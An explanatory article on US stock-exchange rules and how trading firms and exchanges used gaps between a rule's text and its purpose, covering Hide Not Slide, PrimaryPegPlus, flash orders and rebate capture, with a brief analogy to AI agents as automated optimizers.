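# How rule-makers adapt when automated optimizers exploit written rules

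## How an exchange, its rules and fast traders work

A stock exchange brings buyers and sellers of shares together under written rules, and computers now apply most of those rules. In *The Regulation of Trading Markets*, the law professors Mahoney and Rauterberg describe a stock market as a set of rules and procedures more than a place. Many of the traders are also computers. A trading algorithm is an automated optimizer, a program that searches for the actions that score best under given rules, and its score is profit. Sometimes the most profitable action fits the text of a rule but not its purpose, and a strategy that profits from such a gap is called an exploit.

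The rule-maker may be an exchange, a regulator, a legislature or a court that strikes rules down. Each has to decide whether to rewrite the rule, punish the trader or do nothing. US stock markets have an unusually full public record of these decisions, because exchanges must publish their rule changes and regulators must give reasons for theirs. Designers of AI agents, which are also automated optimizers, face the same gap between a rule's wording and its purpose.

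### One order, from arrival to trade

An exchange keeps an order book for each stock, a list of the orders that have not yet traded. A limit order states the worst price its sender will accept, while a market order takes the best price available. The highest price any buyer in the book will pay is the bid, the lowest price any seller will take is the offer, and the difference between them is the spread. Prices move in fixed steps, and the size of each step, called the tick size, is one cent for most US stocks.

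A program called the matching engine processes each order as it arrives. If the incoming order can trade against one already in the book, the engine executes it at once. Otherwise the order rests in the book until someone trades against it or its sender cancels it.

Mahoney and Rauterberg illustrate how orders are ranked with a stock whose best bid is $25.00 until a second buyer bids $25.10. Two more buyers at $25.10, one with a hidden order, complete the example. Suppose the lowest offer is $25.12, so none of the four buyers can trade yet. Then a market order to sell 400 shares arrives.

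| Place in line | Buyer | Bid | Shares wanted | Visible to others | Order of arrival | Shares bought |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | B | $25.10 | 200 | Yes | Second | 200 |
| 2 | D | $25.10 | 500 | Yes | Fourth | 200 |
| 3 | C | $25.10 | 300 | No | Third | 0 |
| 4 | A | $25.00 | 300 | Yes | First | 0 |

Buyer A came first but offered less than the others, so A ranks last. B and D offered the same price, and B ranks ahead of D because B arrived earlier. Ranking orders by price and then by arrival time is called price-time priority. C arrived before D and offered the same price, but ranks behind D because C's order was hidden. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC, 2010) explained in a review of the stock market that exchanges generally rank displayed orders ahead of hidden ones at the same price. A reserve order displays part of its size and hides the rest, and the hidden part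 ranks behind displayed orders at that price.

An order's place in line, called its queue priority, is worth money, since B traded in full and C did not trade at all. D could have moved ahead of B by bidding $25.11, paying one more cent per share. The tick size therefore sets the price of moving ahead in the queue.

### Rebates and speed

Many exchanges also use maker-taker pricing, which pays a rebate to a trader whose resting order trades and charges an access fee to the trader whose incoming order trades against it. An exchange might charge 0.30 cents a share, pay out 0.25 cents and keep the difference. Exchanges adopted the model to attract traders who would place resting orders. The SEC noted that some exchanges have at times paid rebates larger than the fees they collected.

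Rebates and fast computers together made a new kind of business possible. High-frequency traders are firms that trade by computer at very high speed and volume, usually with their own money, although the SEC noted in 2010 that the term had no settled definition. Many submit large numbers of resting orders and cancel a very high percentage of them. They rent space for their servers next to the exchange's matching engine, a service called co-location, and buy data directly from the exchange. Both let them react faster to changes in the market. By 2010 some exchanges answered an order in less than a millisecond.

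Between January 2005 and October 2009, the New York Stock Exchange's (NYSE's) share of trading in its own listed stocks fell from 79.1% to 25.1%, and the time it took to fill a small order that could trade immediately fell from 10.1 seconds to 0.7. Daily trades in those stocks rose from 2.9 million in 2005 to 22.1 million in the first ten months of 2009, while the average trade shrank from 724 shares to 268. The SEC reported these figures without concluding whether long-term investors were better or worse off.

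### Four rules that link the exchanges

When several exchanges trade the same stock, each has its own book and its own queue. The highest bid and lowest offer displayed across all of them form the national best bid and offer, or NBBO. Congress told the SEC in 1975 to help link the separate markets into a national system, and the main rules that now link them come from the SEC's *Regulation NMS* (2005). Four of these rules matter most for fast traders. All four still apply, but the SEC proposed rescinding two of them in *The Trade-Through Rule and Locked and Crossed Markets Provisions of Regulation NMS* (2026). Gayed's *The SEC Wants to Drop the Rule Behind 17 Stock Exchanges* (2026) reported that a senior official expected the first of them to be rescinded in early 2027.

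The first is the Order Protection Rule, Rule 611, which concerns trade-throughs, where one venue executes an order at a worse price than another venue is displaying. The current *§ 242.611 Order protection rule*, in the government's online code of regulations (eCFR), requires each venue to keep and enforce written policies "reasonably designed to prevent trade-throughs". The protection covers only the best displayed price on each exchange, and only if a trader can reach it immediately and automatically. The rule leaves each exchange with its own queue, so a buyer who is hundredth in line on one exchange can be first in line at the same price on another.

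The SEC wanted to reward people who display limit orders and to assure other investors of the best available price. Its staff had found that about one trade in 40 was a trade-through, meaning it took place at a price worse than the best one on display. There were roughly 98,000 of these a day in Nasdaq stocks alone. Under an older agreement among the exchanges, markets only "should avoid" trade-throughs, and a market had to complain afterwards if others ignored its price. Under Rule 611, the SEC expected venues to use "objective standards that are coded into a trading center's automated systems".

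The Commission also replaced a proposed general right to opt out with a list of narrow exceptions. The most important for later events is the intermarket sweep order. A trader who wants to buy quickly at several prices sends orders marked as sweep orders to every exchange with a better protected price, all at the same time and each for the full size displayed there. A venue that receives one can execute it without checking prices elsewhere, because the trader has taken responsibility for that check.

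The SEC foresaw that Rule 611 by itself would invite abuse, because the exchange with the best displayed price could charge almost any fee to brokers who were required to go there. Rule 610(c) therefore caps the access fee at $0.003 a share, or 0.3% of the price for quotations under $1. The cap also keeps displayed prices close to what buyers actually pay, since a share offered at $10.00 costs at most $10.003. The SEC chose a level that few venues exceeded at the time, so the rule disrupted little existing business. The eCFR's *§ 242.610 Access to quotations* now shows a lower cap of $0.001, but the SEC's *Order Granting Temporary Exemptive Relief* (2026) delayed compliance until November 2027, so the old limit remains in effect.

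The ban on locked and crossed markets, originally Rule 610(d) and now 610(e), was a response to an exploit that traders were already using. A market is locked when the best bid on one exchange equals the best offer on another, and crossed when the bid is higher. In a locked market, a buyer and a seller agree on a price but do not trade, in many cases because of fees. Suppose a seller on one exchange offers shares at $10.00. A buyer who takes the offer pays $10.003 per share, including the fee. If the buyer instead posts a bid of $10.00 on a second exchange that pays a rebate of 0.2 cents per share, and a seller accepts it, the buyer pays a net price of $9.998.

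Nasdaq counted an average of 509,018 locks and crosses a day in its stocks during one week of March 2004, of which 194,638 lasted longer than a second. Some traders locked markets for reasons other than rebates. Instinet, an electronic trading venue, told the SEC that they did so when they doubted the other venue's price was really available or did not want to give up their place in a queue. The SEC accepted that its rule would sometimes hide a genuine wish to trade, but decided that whoever displayed a price first deserved the trade.

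Rule 612, the sub-penny rule, protects the queue inside each book. It bars venues and brokers from displaying, ranking or accepting orders priced at $1 or more in steps smaller than one cent. (The eCFR's *§ 242.612 Minimum pricing increment* includes a half-cent step for some stocks, which the SEC has likewise delayed to November 2027.) Before the rule, some electronic venues took orders in tenths of a cent. A trader could then get ahead of an investor's $25.10 bid for 100 shares by bidding $25.101, paying ten cents more in total.

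SEC economists found that sub-penny trades clustered at prices ending in one-tenth and nine-tenths of a cent, as expected if traders were paying the smallest possible amount to get ahead of other orders. Tower Research, a trading firm, objected that brokers improving prices for their customers could produce the same pattern. But the economists also found the clusters on venues where every trade comes from a quotation. INET, a venue that allowed sub-penny orders, offered a stronger counterexample. It reported that in the heavily traded stock JDS Uniphase, the smaller tick cut the average spread to a tenth of a cent, and trades were spread almost evenly across the price steps. SEC staff put the rule's gross cost from wider spreads at about $48 million a year, and critics' estimates were much higher.

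### Who writes the rules

A US stock exchange is both a business and a regulator. Most exchanges belong to profit-making companies, such as Intercontinental Exchange, which owns the NYSE, and earn their income from the firms that trade on them. Each exchange is also a self-regulatory organization, which means it writes and enforces rules for its members. The SEC used this arrangement to ban locked markets. It ordered exchanges to write rules against locking a market and submit them for approval, rather than forbidding traders directly.

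Section 19(b) of the Securities Exchange Act of 1934 governs how exchanges change their rules. An exchange that wants a new order type (a standard instruction for pricing, showing, ranking and executing an order) files the proposed text and its reasons with the SEC. The SEC publishes the proposal for comment and then has 45 days to approve or reject it, extend the period, or open a longer proceeding. It must make a final decision within 240 days. Fee changes take effect when the exchange files them, but the SEC has 60 days to suspend them.

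Brokers run private trading systems, including "dark pools" that do not display their orders to the public. These systems must register as brokers and join the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), the self-regulatory organization for brokers, but they do not have to file rule changes with the SEC.

A different agency, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), regulates futures. A futures exchange can usually certify for itself that a new rule is lawful, and the rule takes effect after ten business days unless the CFTC intervenes. In the European Union, a law called MiFID II sets the framework, the European Securities and Markets Authority drafts the technical standards, and national regulators supervise the venues. Britain has its own regulator, the Financial Conduct Authority. Neither the EU nor Britain has an equivalent of Rule 611, and both rely on a broker's duty of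 best execution. That duty is a principle, meaning a broad requirement that someone must interpret case by case. The one-cent tick is a prescriptive rule, because its text fixes in advance what is allowed.

### Violations, exploits and requested features

Critics who accuse fast traders of gaming the market may mean quite different kinds of conduct, some of it plainly illegal. US law prohibits spoofing, for example, which is placing orders with the intent to cancel them before execution, usually to give a false impression of demand. Spoofing is hard to prove because honest high-frequency traders also cancel most of their orders, and the only difference is intent.

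Other conduct follows the text of a rule but defeats its purpose. Before 2005, exchanges divided the revenue from the public data feed largely by the number of trades each one reported, whatever their size, and some passed part of the money back to traders. Traders responded by "trade shredding", splitting a large trade into a string of 100-share trades, all of them real and all counted under the formula. The SEC changed the formula, noting that the old one also encouraged wash sales, in which a trader in effect sells to itself. A wash sale made to fake activity both exploits the formula and breaks the law.

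A trader may also use what the rule-maker built as it was meant to be used. Someone who sends intermarket sweep orders, for example, relies on an exception that the SEC wrote for that use. Mahoney and Rauterberg describe trading strategies that depend on complex order types, which venues create to supplement ordinary market and limit orders. When an exchange designs an order type at the request of its fastest customers and the SEC approves it, those customers have not found a gap in the rules. Anyone who objects to the result is objecting to a choice made by the exchange or the SEC.

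The same act can move from one category to another. In 2004 the exchanges' own agreement discouraged locked markets in NYSE-listed stocks, but nothing similar covered Nasdaq stocks. A trader who locked the market to earn a rebate was therefore going against a rule if the stock was NYSE-listed and exploiting the lack of one if it was a Nasdaq stock. Once Regulation NMS took effect, regularly locking the market broke exchange rules for both groups of stocks.

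### How traders find the gaps

Trading suits this kind of search. The rulebook is public and the matching engine applies it the same way every time, so a firm can send a few small orders and see within moments how many dollars they made or lost. People at the firm usually read the filings and think of the strategy. Programs then test variations and keep whatever earns money, and no one has to consider what a rule was for.

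A tiny gain per share is enough to pay for the effort. NYSE-listed stocks traded 5.9 billion shares a day in 2009. An advantage of a tenth of a cent per share on one percent of that volume would be worth $59,000 a day, or nearly $15 million a year.

Competition pushes firms to use gaps in the rules, because a firm that doesn't will lose trades to those that do. Exchanges face the same pressure. In August 2003 Nasdaq asked the SEC for permission to cut its tick to a tenth of a cent, saying that it felt compelled to match the electronic venues that already allowed such prices. At the same time, it petitioned the SEC to impose one uniform tick on everybody.

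## Order types built around the rules

One way exchanges compete for orders is by offering new order types. An exchange builds each order type into its matching engine, so a trader who wants a particular result under the rules can ask for software that produces it every time. Li, Ye and Zheng (2023), in *Refusing the best price?*, cite a count of 133 order types on US stock exchanges in 2014. Exchanges had designed most of them after Regulation NMS, for traders who did not want an exchange to send their orders elsewhere.

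### Hide Not Slide

The ban on locked markets caused a problem for such traders. Suppose the best bid anywhere is $7.99 and the best offer, on another exchange, is $8.00. A trader sends a venue a non-routable order to buy at $8.00, meaning the venue may execute, keep or cancel the order but may not pass it on. The venue has no seller at $8.00, and it cannot display an $8.00 bid without locking the market.

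Direct Edge, which ran the electronic trading venues EDGA and EDGX, handled these orders by "price sliding". It moved the order to $7.99, the nearest price it could legally display, and moved it back to $8.00 once the offer elsewhere had risen. In May 2009 it introduced an alternative, Hide Not Slide. These details come from the SEC order that settled charges against both venues, *In the Matter of EDGA Exchange, Inc., and EDGX Exchange, Inc.* (2015).

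| Order to buy at $8.00 | Ordinary price sliding | Hide Not Slide (2009 version) |
|---|---|---|
| Displayed price while the best offer is $8.00 | $7.99 | $7.99 |
| Ranked price, the most the order can pay | $7.99 | $8.00, hidden |
| Displayed price after the offer rises to $8.01 | $8.00 | $8.00 |
| Time stamp after the rise | New | Original |

In a hypothetical case, an investor's order arrives at 10:00:00 and slides in the ordinary way. A trading firm's Hide Not Slide order arrives one second later. At 10:00:05 the offer elsewhere rises to $8.01, and the venue displays both bids at $8.00. The investor's order gets a new time stamp of 10:00:05, while the firm's order keeps its original stamp of 10:00:01. The firm is therefore first in line, although its order arrived second and both buyers were willing to pay $8.00 from the start.

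The firm also had an advantage before the offer moved. During the four seconds when both orders were waiting, a seller arriving at the venue could trade with the firm at $8.00 but with the investor only at $7.99, so the firm's order would trade first. Both buyers had named the same price, so the investor would lose the trade because of an instruction on the order.

Hide Not Slide complied with the text of the locking ban, which covers only displayed quotations. The SEC had wanted to reward whoever displayed a price first and to stop buyers and sellers from agreeing on a price without trading. Hide Not Slide left buyers and sellers in that position, with a visible offer at $8.00 on one exchange and a hidden bid at $8.00 on another. Ordinary sliding did not produce a trade either, but it made the buyer lose a place in the queue.

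The idea came from a customer, a high-frequency trading firm that the SEC called Trading Firm A. In late 2008 the firm asked Direct Edge for a way to keep its queue position. It made its money from spreads and rebates, and said it needed to be confident of getting in and out of trades at the prices it intended. Under ordinary sliding, its orders sometimes ended up behind orders that had arrived later. Sometimes they executed as the incoming side of a trade, so the firm paid a fee when it had expected a rebate. The firm told Direct Edge that other venues already offered something similar.

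Trading Firm A was then sending Direct Edge 4 to 5 million orders a day, and said the new order type would probably raise that to 12 to 15 million. Direct Edge agreed, partly because more orders meant more trades and revenue for it, and partly because it thought similar firms would benefit too.

### What Direct Edge filed and whom it told

Direct Edge was open with its customers about Hide Not Slide at first. On May 27, 2009 it emailed them a notice explaining that orders using Hide Not Slide would keep their priority. That month it also applied to turn EDGA and EDGX into registered exchanges, which required it to file proposed rules with the SEC. It kept changing Hide Not Slide while the application was pending but did not update the filing.

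The largest change was on EDGX, which was adding a hidden order that could trade only at the midpoint between the best bid and the best offer. When EDGX opened as an exchange in July 2010, it still displayed the $8.00 buy order at $7.99 but ranked it at the midpoint, $7.995, with discretion to pay up to $8.00. If the offer then rose, EDGX gave the order a new time stamp but placed it ahead of almost every other order at $8.00, including those that had slid earlier. EDGA kept the 2009 ranking at $8.00 and usually the original time stamp.

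Direct Edge had discussed the EDGX design with Trading Firm A and a second high-frequency firm. Both disliked the midpoint ranking because they wanted to know exactly what price their orders stood at. They also objected to a plan to rank the new midpoint orders ahead of theirs. Direct Edge kept the midpoint ranking but put Hide Not Slide orders first.

Traders mark an order "post only" to make sure that it trades only after resting in the book, and so earns a rebate. The second firm also asked for its post-only orders to trade at once whenever the better price was worth more than the lost rebate, and Direct Edge agreed to this too. The design suited the exchange, which could charge both sides of a midpoint trade a fee instead of paying one of them a rebate.

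Together, these features could break the exchange's own priority rule. Suppose a seller was already offering shares at $8.00 on EDGX when a post-only Hide Not Slide order to buy at $8.00 arrived. The two orders did not trade, because the buyer had asked not to trade on arrival. If a second seller then came in at $8.00, that seller traded with the buyer while the first was still waiting. After some members complained, EDGX changed the software in September 2010, again without filing a rule change.

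The rules that the SEC approved described a single "displayed price sliding process", but the exchanges ran three: Hide Not Slide, ordinary sliding (which they called Price Adjust) and Single Re-Price, which moved an order only once. The approved text did not use the name Hide Not Slide or mention the midpoint. The technical manuals had more detail but described the EDGX ranking incorrectly. Direct Edge gave a full and correct account to the two firms it had consulted, to a third high-frequency firm in June 2010, and to some others that asked.

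Direct Edge's commercial reasons for favoring these firms are clearest in October 2010, when EDGX was about to switch its default setting from Hide Not Slide back to Price Adjust. Direct Edge noted internally that it could lose substantial revenue if key high-frequency firms failed to mark their orders for Hide Not Slide in time. It reminded those firms to do so. Members who had never heard of Hide Not Slide lost the queue priority that the old default had given them.

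In January 2015 the exchanges agreed to pay $14 million, without admitting or denying the findings. The SEC (2015) said this was its largest penalty against a national securities exchange and its first case mainly about order types. It found that the exchanges had failed to file accurate rules and had failed to follow the rules on file. These failures also breached a 2011 order telling the same exchanges to stop such violations.

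The SEC did not find that Hide Not Slide itself was unlawful. In October and November 2014, weeks before the settlement, it had approved new rules that described the order type correctly. An exchange may therefore build a queue advantage for its largest customers, as long as it describes the advantage accurately and the SEC accepts it as fair. The SEC did not estimate other members' losses in its findings.

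### PrimaryPegPlus, which the text forbade

Three days after the Direct Edge settlement, the SEC announced a case in which the order type did break a rule. The bank UBS ran one of the largest US dark pools, which offered an order type called PrimaryPegPlus from June 2010 to March 2011. Traders chose a percentage of the spread, and the system added that amount to the best bid or subtracted it from the best offer.

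The SEC (2015) took its example from UBS's own manual. With a best bid of $50.00 and a best offer of $50.02, a buyer who chose to add 10% of the spread had an order at $50.002, which ranked ahead of every bid at $50.00 for an extra 20 cents per 100 shares. UBS at first accepted as little as 1% of the spread, or two cents per 100 shares in this example. It decided that this was too small and raised the minimum to 10% in August 2010. One high-frequency firm then stopped using the order type, apparently because it wanted the priority only at the lower price.

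Rule 612 prohibits a venue from accepting or ranking orders priced in fractions of a cent, and UBS had told the SEC in a confidential filing that its dark pool would accept only whole-penny prices. The rule does allow a trade at the midpoint of the spread, even if that falls on half a cent. Another UBS order type let traders set a price one cent above or below the midpoint, so whether it complied depended on the spread. With a spread of two cents the price was in whole pennies, but with a spread of three cents, such as $30.00 to $30.03, it was an illegal $30.005 or $30.025.

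Sellers who traded with a PrimaryPegPlus buyer received slightly more than the best bid, but traders with ordinary bids at $50.00 lost their place in line, and many had no way of knowing why. UBS had promoted PrimaryPegPlus almost entirely to market makers (firms that continuously quote prices to buy and sell) and high-frequency firms, starting more than three months before its launch. The dark pool's manager wrote that he did not want to push it too hard to all subscribers until he had seen the results with two such firms. About eight of the roughly 35 subscribers at launch never received notice of it.

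UBS also sent one high-frequency firm a spreadsheet showing which of its past trades had been with retail orders, so that the firm could adjust its algorithms to trade with more of them. UBS withdrew PrimaryPegPlus on March 11, 2011, after SEC examiners asked about it. In 2015 UBS paid more than $14.4 million, including what the SEC (2015) called its largest penalty against a trading system of this kind. The charges covered several other failings, among them a hidden feature that kept orders from UBS's own algorithms away from high-frequency traders. UBS neither admitted nor denied the findings.

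### Flash orders, which the text allowed

An exchange that used flash orders could cite a written exception. Suppose the best offer was $20.15, and a buyer sent an order at that price to an exchange that had no seller at $20.15. The exchange would normally route the order to a market displaying the offer. If the buyer had allowed a flash, the exchange first showed the order to its own data subscribers, usually for a second or less. A fast trader could sell to the buyer at $20.15 in that time. If nobody responded, the exchange generally routed the order away.

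Rule 602 requires exchanges to send their best bids and offers to the public data feed, except those "executed immediately after communication" or withdrawn at once. The SEC wrote this exception in 1978 for traders who shouted prices on a crowded floor, where a bid could be gone before a clerk could report it. In 2004 it let an options exchange apply the exception to electronic orders, which the exchange flashed for three seconds. The SEC approved a similar plan for stocks in 2006 and received no comments on it.

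In May 2009 the exchanges Nasdaq and BATS filed their own versions. These took effect immediately because the SEC had already approved the idea, but this time there were objections. The owner of the NYSE argued that half a second could not count as "immediate" when traders measured their reactions in microseconds. GETCO, itself a high-speed trading firm, warned that traders would have less reason to display good prices if they could wait for flashed orders. Direct Edge, which ran the best-known flash program, replied that it sent the data free to anyone who wanted it and that customers paid less and had more of each order filled.

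In September 2009, the SEC's *Elimination of Flash Order Exception From Rule 602 of Regulation NMS* proposed to delete the exception. The SEC reasoned that providing the data for free was not enough, because only traders with very fast systems could respond in time. It was also concerned about the seller who had publicly displayed $20.15 on another exchange and then lost the trade to someone who had displayed nothing. The proposal would also have applied the locking ban to flash orders. The SEC had not done this before, although a flashed bid at $20.15 matched a displayed offer at the same price.

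Flash trades made up about 3.1% of stock volume and 1.9% of options volume in July 2009. Under public criticism and the prospect of a ban, Nasdaq, its sister exchange Nasdaq OMX BX and BATS stopped offering flash orders on September 1. The SEC had not yet published its proposal, and the exception that allowed them was still in place. In 2010 the SEC reopened the comment period, but only for listed options, and its comment file lists meetings with GETCO that December. The SEC does not appear to have adopted a final rule. The proposal was also not among those it formally withdrew in June 2025, since LexBlog's *SEC Announces Withdrawal of Proposed Rulemaking Actions* (2025) dates the earliest of those to October 2020.

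### Exact text and fewer order types

The SEC's main remedy for Hide Not Slide was a more exact rulebook. Under the settlement, EDGA and EDGX had to record who had asked for each new order type and why, assess its likely effect on the market, and give every member the same information. Their chief executive had to certify each year for three years that the rules described every order type. If the SEC found gaps, it could make the exchanges hire a consultant to check the rules against "the full range of potential order book and execution scenarios".

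That standard is hard to meet because each instruction can interact with every other one, as the first seller in the post-only example discovered, so the text grows much faster than the number of instructions. A complete rulebook lets a small broker learn what the largest firms know, if the broker has time to read it. It also gives an automated optimizer a more reliable description of the system it is searching.

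Some exchanges tried to reduce the number of combinations. In June 2014, NYSE Arca, which has the same owner as the NYSE, asked the SEC for permission to drop five kinds of order that hid or varied part of their size or price, all but one kind of "cross" order (which pairs a buyer and seller in advance), and several rarely needed combinations. It said it wanted to simplify its rules. The SEC approved the request two months later in an order published in the Federal Register as *Self-Regulatory Organizations; NYSE Arca, Inc.; Order Granting Approval of Proposed Rule Change*. The SEC received no comments and expected the change to simplify matters only "to a degree".

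Exchanges kept inventing new order types after the pruning. According to Li and colleagues, the NYSE itself introduced orders in 2014 that never take the incoming side of a trade, later revised them to allow it when the price was at least a cent better, and added a form of price sliding in 2016.

EDGX replaced Hide Not Slide in July 2015 with an instruction called Display-Price Sliding. According to the notice that the SEC (2015) published, the reason was that the owner of the BATS exchanges had merged with Direct Edge and wanted EDGX to work like BZX, the main BATS exchange. If a buyer using the new instruction bids $10.12 while another exchange is offering shares at $10.12, EDGX displays the order at $10.11 and ranks it, hidden, at $10.12. This is very close to the 2009 version of Hide Not Slide. The order does receive a new time stamp when its displayed price rises, but orders of this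 type keep their original sequence among themselves.

EDGX also stopped repricing post-only orders that would lock a quotation on EDGX itself, and would instead either execute or cancel them. EDGX had replaced the hidden ranking at the locking price with a midpoint ranking by the time it opened as an exchange in 2010. The 2015 change restored the earlier ranking, this time describing it in the rulebook.

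### What fees had to do with it

Li and colleagues investigated why traders wanted such orders. The NYSE gave them a private database of every message it received for 109 stocks between January 2010 and March 2011. They chose the stocks by ranking 1,086 NYSE companies by trading volume and taking every tenth one. Unlike public data, which show only whether an order rested or traded on arrival, the private records also show each order's instructions and whether the NYSE sent it to another exchange.

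For each order that the NYSE routed away, the study compared the price received with the order's limit price, or with the best NYSE price for market orders, and then accounted for fees. About 31% of the routed volume went elsewhere because of Rule 611, the ban on trade-throughs, and it always gained at least one cent a share, more than the 0.3-cent routing fee. Another 7% went elsewhere to avoid crossing the market and also got a better price. The remaining 62%, which went elsewhere only to avoid locking the market, got the same price it would have had on the NYSE and was worse off after fees.

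In a typical case, a buyer bid $5.00 on the NYSE while Nasdaq had an offer at $5.00. The NYSE sent the order to Nasdaq, where the buyer paid $5.00 plus 0.3 cents a share. If the order had rested and traded on the NYSE, the buyer would have earned 0.1 cents a share. The 0.4-cent difference was more than many fast traders made on a trade. They could avoid the routing fee with a "do not ship" instruction, which told the NYSE to cancel an order it would otherwise have to route. Limit orders with this instruction earned on average 0.0157% of the value traded, and would have lost 0.0089% if their senders had paid the fee.

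Two increases in the NYSE's rebate allowed a more direct test. If traders used the instruction because of fees, they should have used it more after each increase, especially in stocks with narrow spreads, where a fraction of a cent matters most.

| NYSE rebate per share | Do-not-ship share of resting-type orders, month before | Month after | Change in narrow-spread stocks | Change in wide-spread stocks |
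|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 to 0.13 cents, May 2010 | 33.05% | 35.33% | +2.86 points | +0.24 points |
| 0.13 to 0.15 cents, January 2011 | 35.65% | 36.87% | +3.20 points | +0.65 points |

The pattern fits the prediction, and the changes in wide-spread stocks were too small to distinguish from chance. May 2010 was unusual because prices collapsed and recovered within minutes in the "flash crash" of May 6, but the January test gave nearly the same result. Both tests measure only how often traders used an existing instruction. The conclusion that fees also drove the invention of new order types rests on the design of the later ones, most of which cancel, hide or reprice an order so that it does not lock the market. Trading Firm A's complaint about unexpected fees fits that explanation, but the firm complained even more about its place in the queue, which would have mattered to it without any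 rebate.

The SEC intended the intermarket sweep order for large trades at several prices. If an exchange's data still showed a better price elsewhere, the exchange would route or reject an ordinary order but execute a sweep order at once. In the NYSE data, sweep orders that traded immediately or not at all made up 15.66% of volume, but they averaged only 244 shares and more than 99% of them traded at a single price. Li and colleagues conclude that fast traders mainly used these orders to hit out-of-date quotations.

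Altogether, orders that the NYSE could not route accounted for 57% of its trading outside the auctions. By June 2021 the figure was 79%.

### Whether complex orders serve real needs

Exchanges and traders defend complex orders by arguing that people want different things from a trade, and the NYSE data largely support this. Li and colleagues estimated what would have happened if traders whose limit orders the NYSE routed away had refused the routing and tried again later. By the end of the day, the price had moved against these traders by an average of 0.0413%, about twice what they paid in fees. For traders who had used the do-not-ship instruction, the corresponding cost was close to zero, so both groups had apparently made a sensible choice.

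The do-not-ship orders also helped other traders. Almost 12% of them improved on the best NYSE price when they arrived, compared with less than 3% of plain limit orders. Some complicated orders have nothing to do with speed. One, called "buy minus zero plus", keeps the price a company pays to buy back its own shares below a limit the SEC set to discourage manipulation. An earlier version of the study, *Financial Regulation, Clientele Segmentation, and Stock Exchange Order Types* (2021), treats it as another order type that exists because of a regulation.

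The evidence is a limited defense of Hide Not Slide. The NYSE did not offer that order type during the study period, and the data do not identify traders, so Li and colleagues inferred who was fast from how quickly orders reacted. They also acknowledge that if some orders can move ahead in the queue, other traders may have to give up waiting and pay a fee to trade immediately. The study does not measure how much this would cost them.

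A choice between order types is also of little use to someone who does not know about it. The investor in the $8.00 example might well have preferred Hide Not Slide, and so might the UBS subscribers who were bidding $50.00. Direct Edge and UBS could have served different customers and still explained the options to all of them.

The rules created much of the need for these order types. Traders want to avoid being routed to a locked price because the locking ban forces them into a trade they did not ask for, and fees make that trade expensive. Li and colleagues suggest that the SEC could let traders lock the market after declaring that they intend to supply a resting order, while still routing the orders of those who would rather trade. They also discuss comparing prices after fees, lowering the fee cap and shrinking the tick. If the SEC adopts its 2026 proposal to rescind the locking ban,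 exchanges will no longer need price sliding to comply, but traders who want to be first in the queue will still have reason to ask for other order types.

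## Rebates, fees and attempts to change them

Rebates influenced the design of order types, and they also make some trades profitable that would otherwise earn nothing. Suppose an exchange charges 0.3 cents a share for an incoming order and pays 0.2 cents a share to the trader whose resting order it fills. The best bid for a stock is $10.00 and the best offer is $10.01. A trading firm bids $10.00, and a seller trades with it. The best bid then falls to $9.99 and the best offer to $10.00. The firm offers its shares at $10.00, and a buyer takes them. The firm has bought and sold at the same price, but it earns 0.4 cents a share from the two rebates.

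The firm bought and sold at the same price but earned the rebate both times, so it makes 0.4 cents a share, or $40 on 10,000 shares. The seller and the buyer paid the exchange a total of 0.6 cents a share, and the exchange keeps the remaining 0.2 cents. This strategy is called rebate capture.

If nobody buys at $10.00 and the firm sells to the $9.99 bid instead, it loses a cent on the price, keeps one rebate and pays one fee, for a loss of 1.1 cents a share. At these rates, it has to sell at $10.00 about 73% of the time to break even. An order near the front of the queue is more likely to trade before the price moves, which helps explain why such firms cared so much about queue priority.

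The firm has supplied the exchange with two resting orders, so it is using the fee schedule as intended. But the exchange pays for every resting order that trades, whether or not the order helped anyone else. An automated optimizer that searches for profit will therefore find trades that are worth making only for the rebate.

### One displayed price, several real ones

Rule 610(c) caps the access fee and does not mention rebates, but exchanges pay rebates mostly out of fees, so the cap in effect limits both. The SEC estimated that most exchanges keep about 0.02 cents a share, according to Garcia's (2025) appeals court opinion in *Cboe Global Markets, Inc. v. Securities and Exchange Commission*. The SEC based this estimate on comment letters and staff conversations with the industry, and acknowledged that the estimate was uncertain. An exchange that charges the maximum of 0.3 cents and keeps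 0.02 can pay a rebate of 0.28 cents.

Some exchanges, called inverted or taker-maker, instead charge a fee on the resting order and pay a rebate on the incoming one. According to an earlier ruling from the same court, *New York Stock Exchange LLC v. Securities and Exchange Commission* (Edwards and Pillard, 2020), seven of the 13 exchanges then trading stocks were maker-taker, four were inverted, and two charged a flat fee or none.

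Three exchanges might all display a bid of $10.00, with these results for the people who trade:

| Exchange | Resting buyer | Incoming seller | Buyer's cost after fees | Seller's proceeds after fees |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maker-taker | Earns 0.2 cents | Pays 0.3 cents | $9.998 | $9.997 |
| No fees | Pays nothing | Pays nothing | $10.000 | $10.000 |
| Inverted | Pays 0.2 cents | Earns 0.15 cents | $10.002 | $10.0015 |

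A seller who cares about fees goes to the inverted exchange first. A buyer who rests an order there pays 0.2 cents a share to trade sooner, while a buyer on the maker-taker exchange receives a rebate but waits longer. The sub-penny rule prevents exchanges from displaying bids in such small steps, but fees create equally small differences in what traders pay, which the displayed prices don't show.

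Most investors never see these amounts, because their brokers typically pay the fees and keep the rebates. That gives brokers a conflict of interest. Suppose a customer wants to buy at $10.00 and the broker must choose where to post the order. The broker earns 0.2 cents a share on the maker-taker exchange and pays 0.2 cents on the inverted one. The customer pays $10.00 either way and cares only about whether the order trades. If sellers go to the inverted exchange first and the price then rises, an order on the maker-taker exchange may not trade, and the customer may have to pay $10.01 or more.

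No one knows how often brokers give in to this temptation. The SEC said in 2018 that it could not tell from the existing evidence, and it was still uncertain in 2024. Exchanges that later sued the SEC complained that it had not identified a single real case.

### Volume tiers

Exchanges also vary their fees and rebates with the number of shares a member trades in a month. Suppose an exchange pays 0.20 cents a share to members that trade fewer than 50 million shares, and 0.25 cents on every share to those that reach 50 million. A broker that ends the month at 48 million shares earns $96,000. Another two million shares would raise that to $125,000. The extra $29,000 is 1.45 cents for each additional share, which is more than the one-cent tick. Near the end of the month, the broker has a strong reason to send orders to that exchange even if another would serve its customers better.

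Tiers also favor large brokers over small ones. In October 2023 the SEC proposed banning volume-based pricing on orders that brokers handle for customers (SEC, 2023). Exchanges could have kept tiers for members' own trading if they disclosed more about them and adopted rules against evasion. Nasdaq argued that the ban would harm competition between exchanges and off-exchange venues, and that publishing more about tiers could mislead people. The SEC withdrew the proposal in June 2025 (*Volume-Based Exchange Transaction Pricing for NMS Stocks*, 2025).

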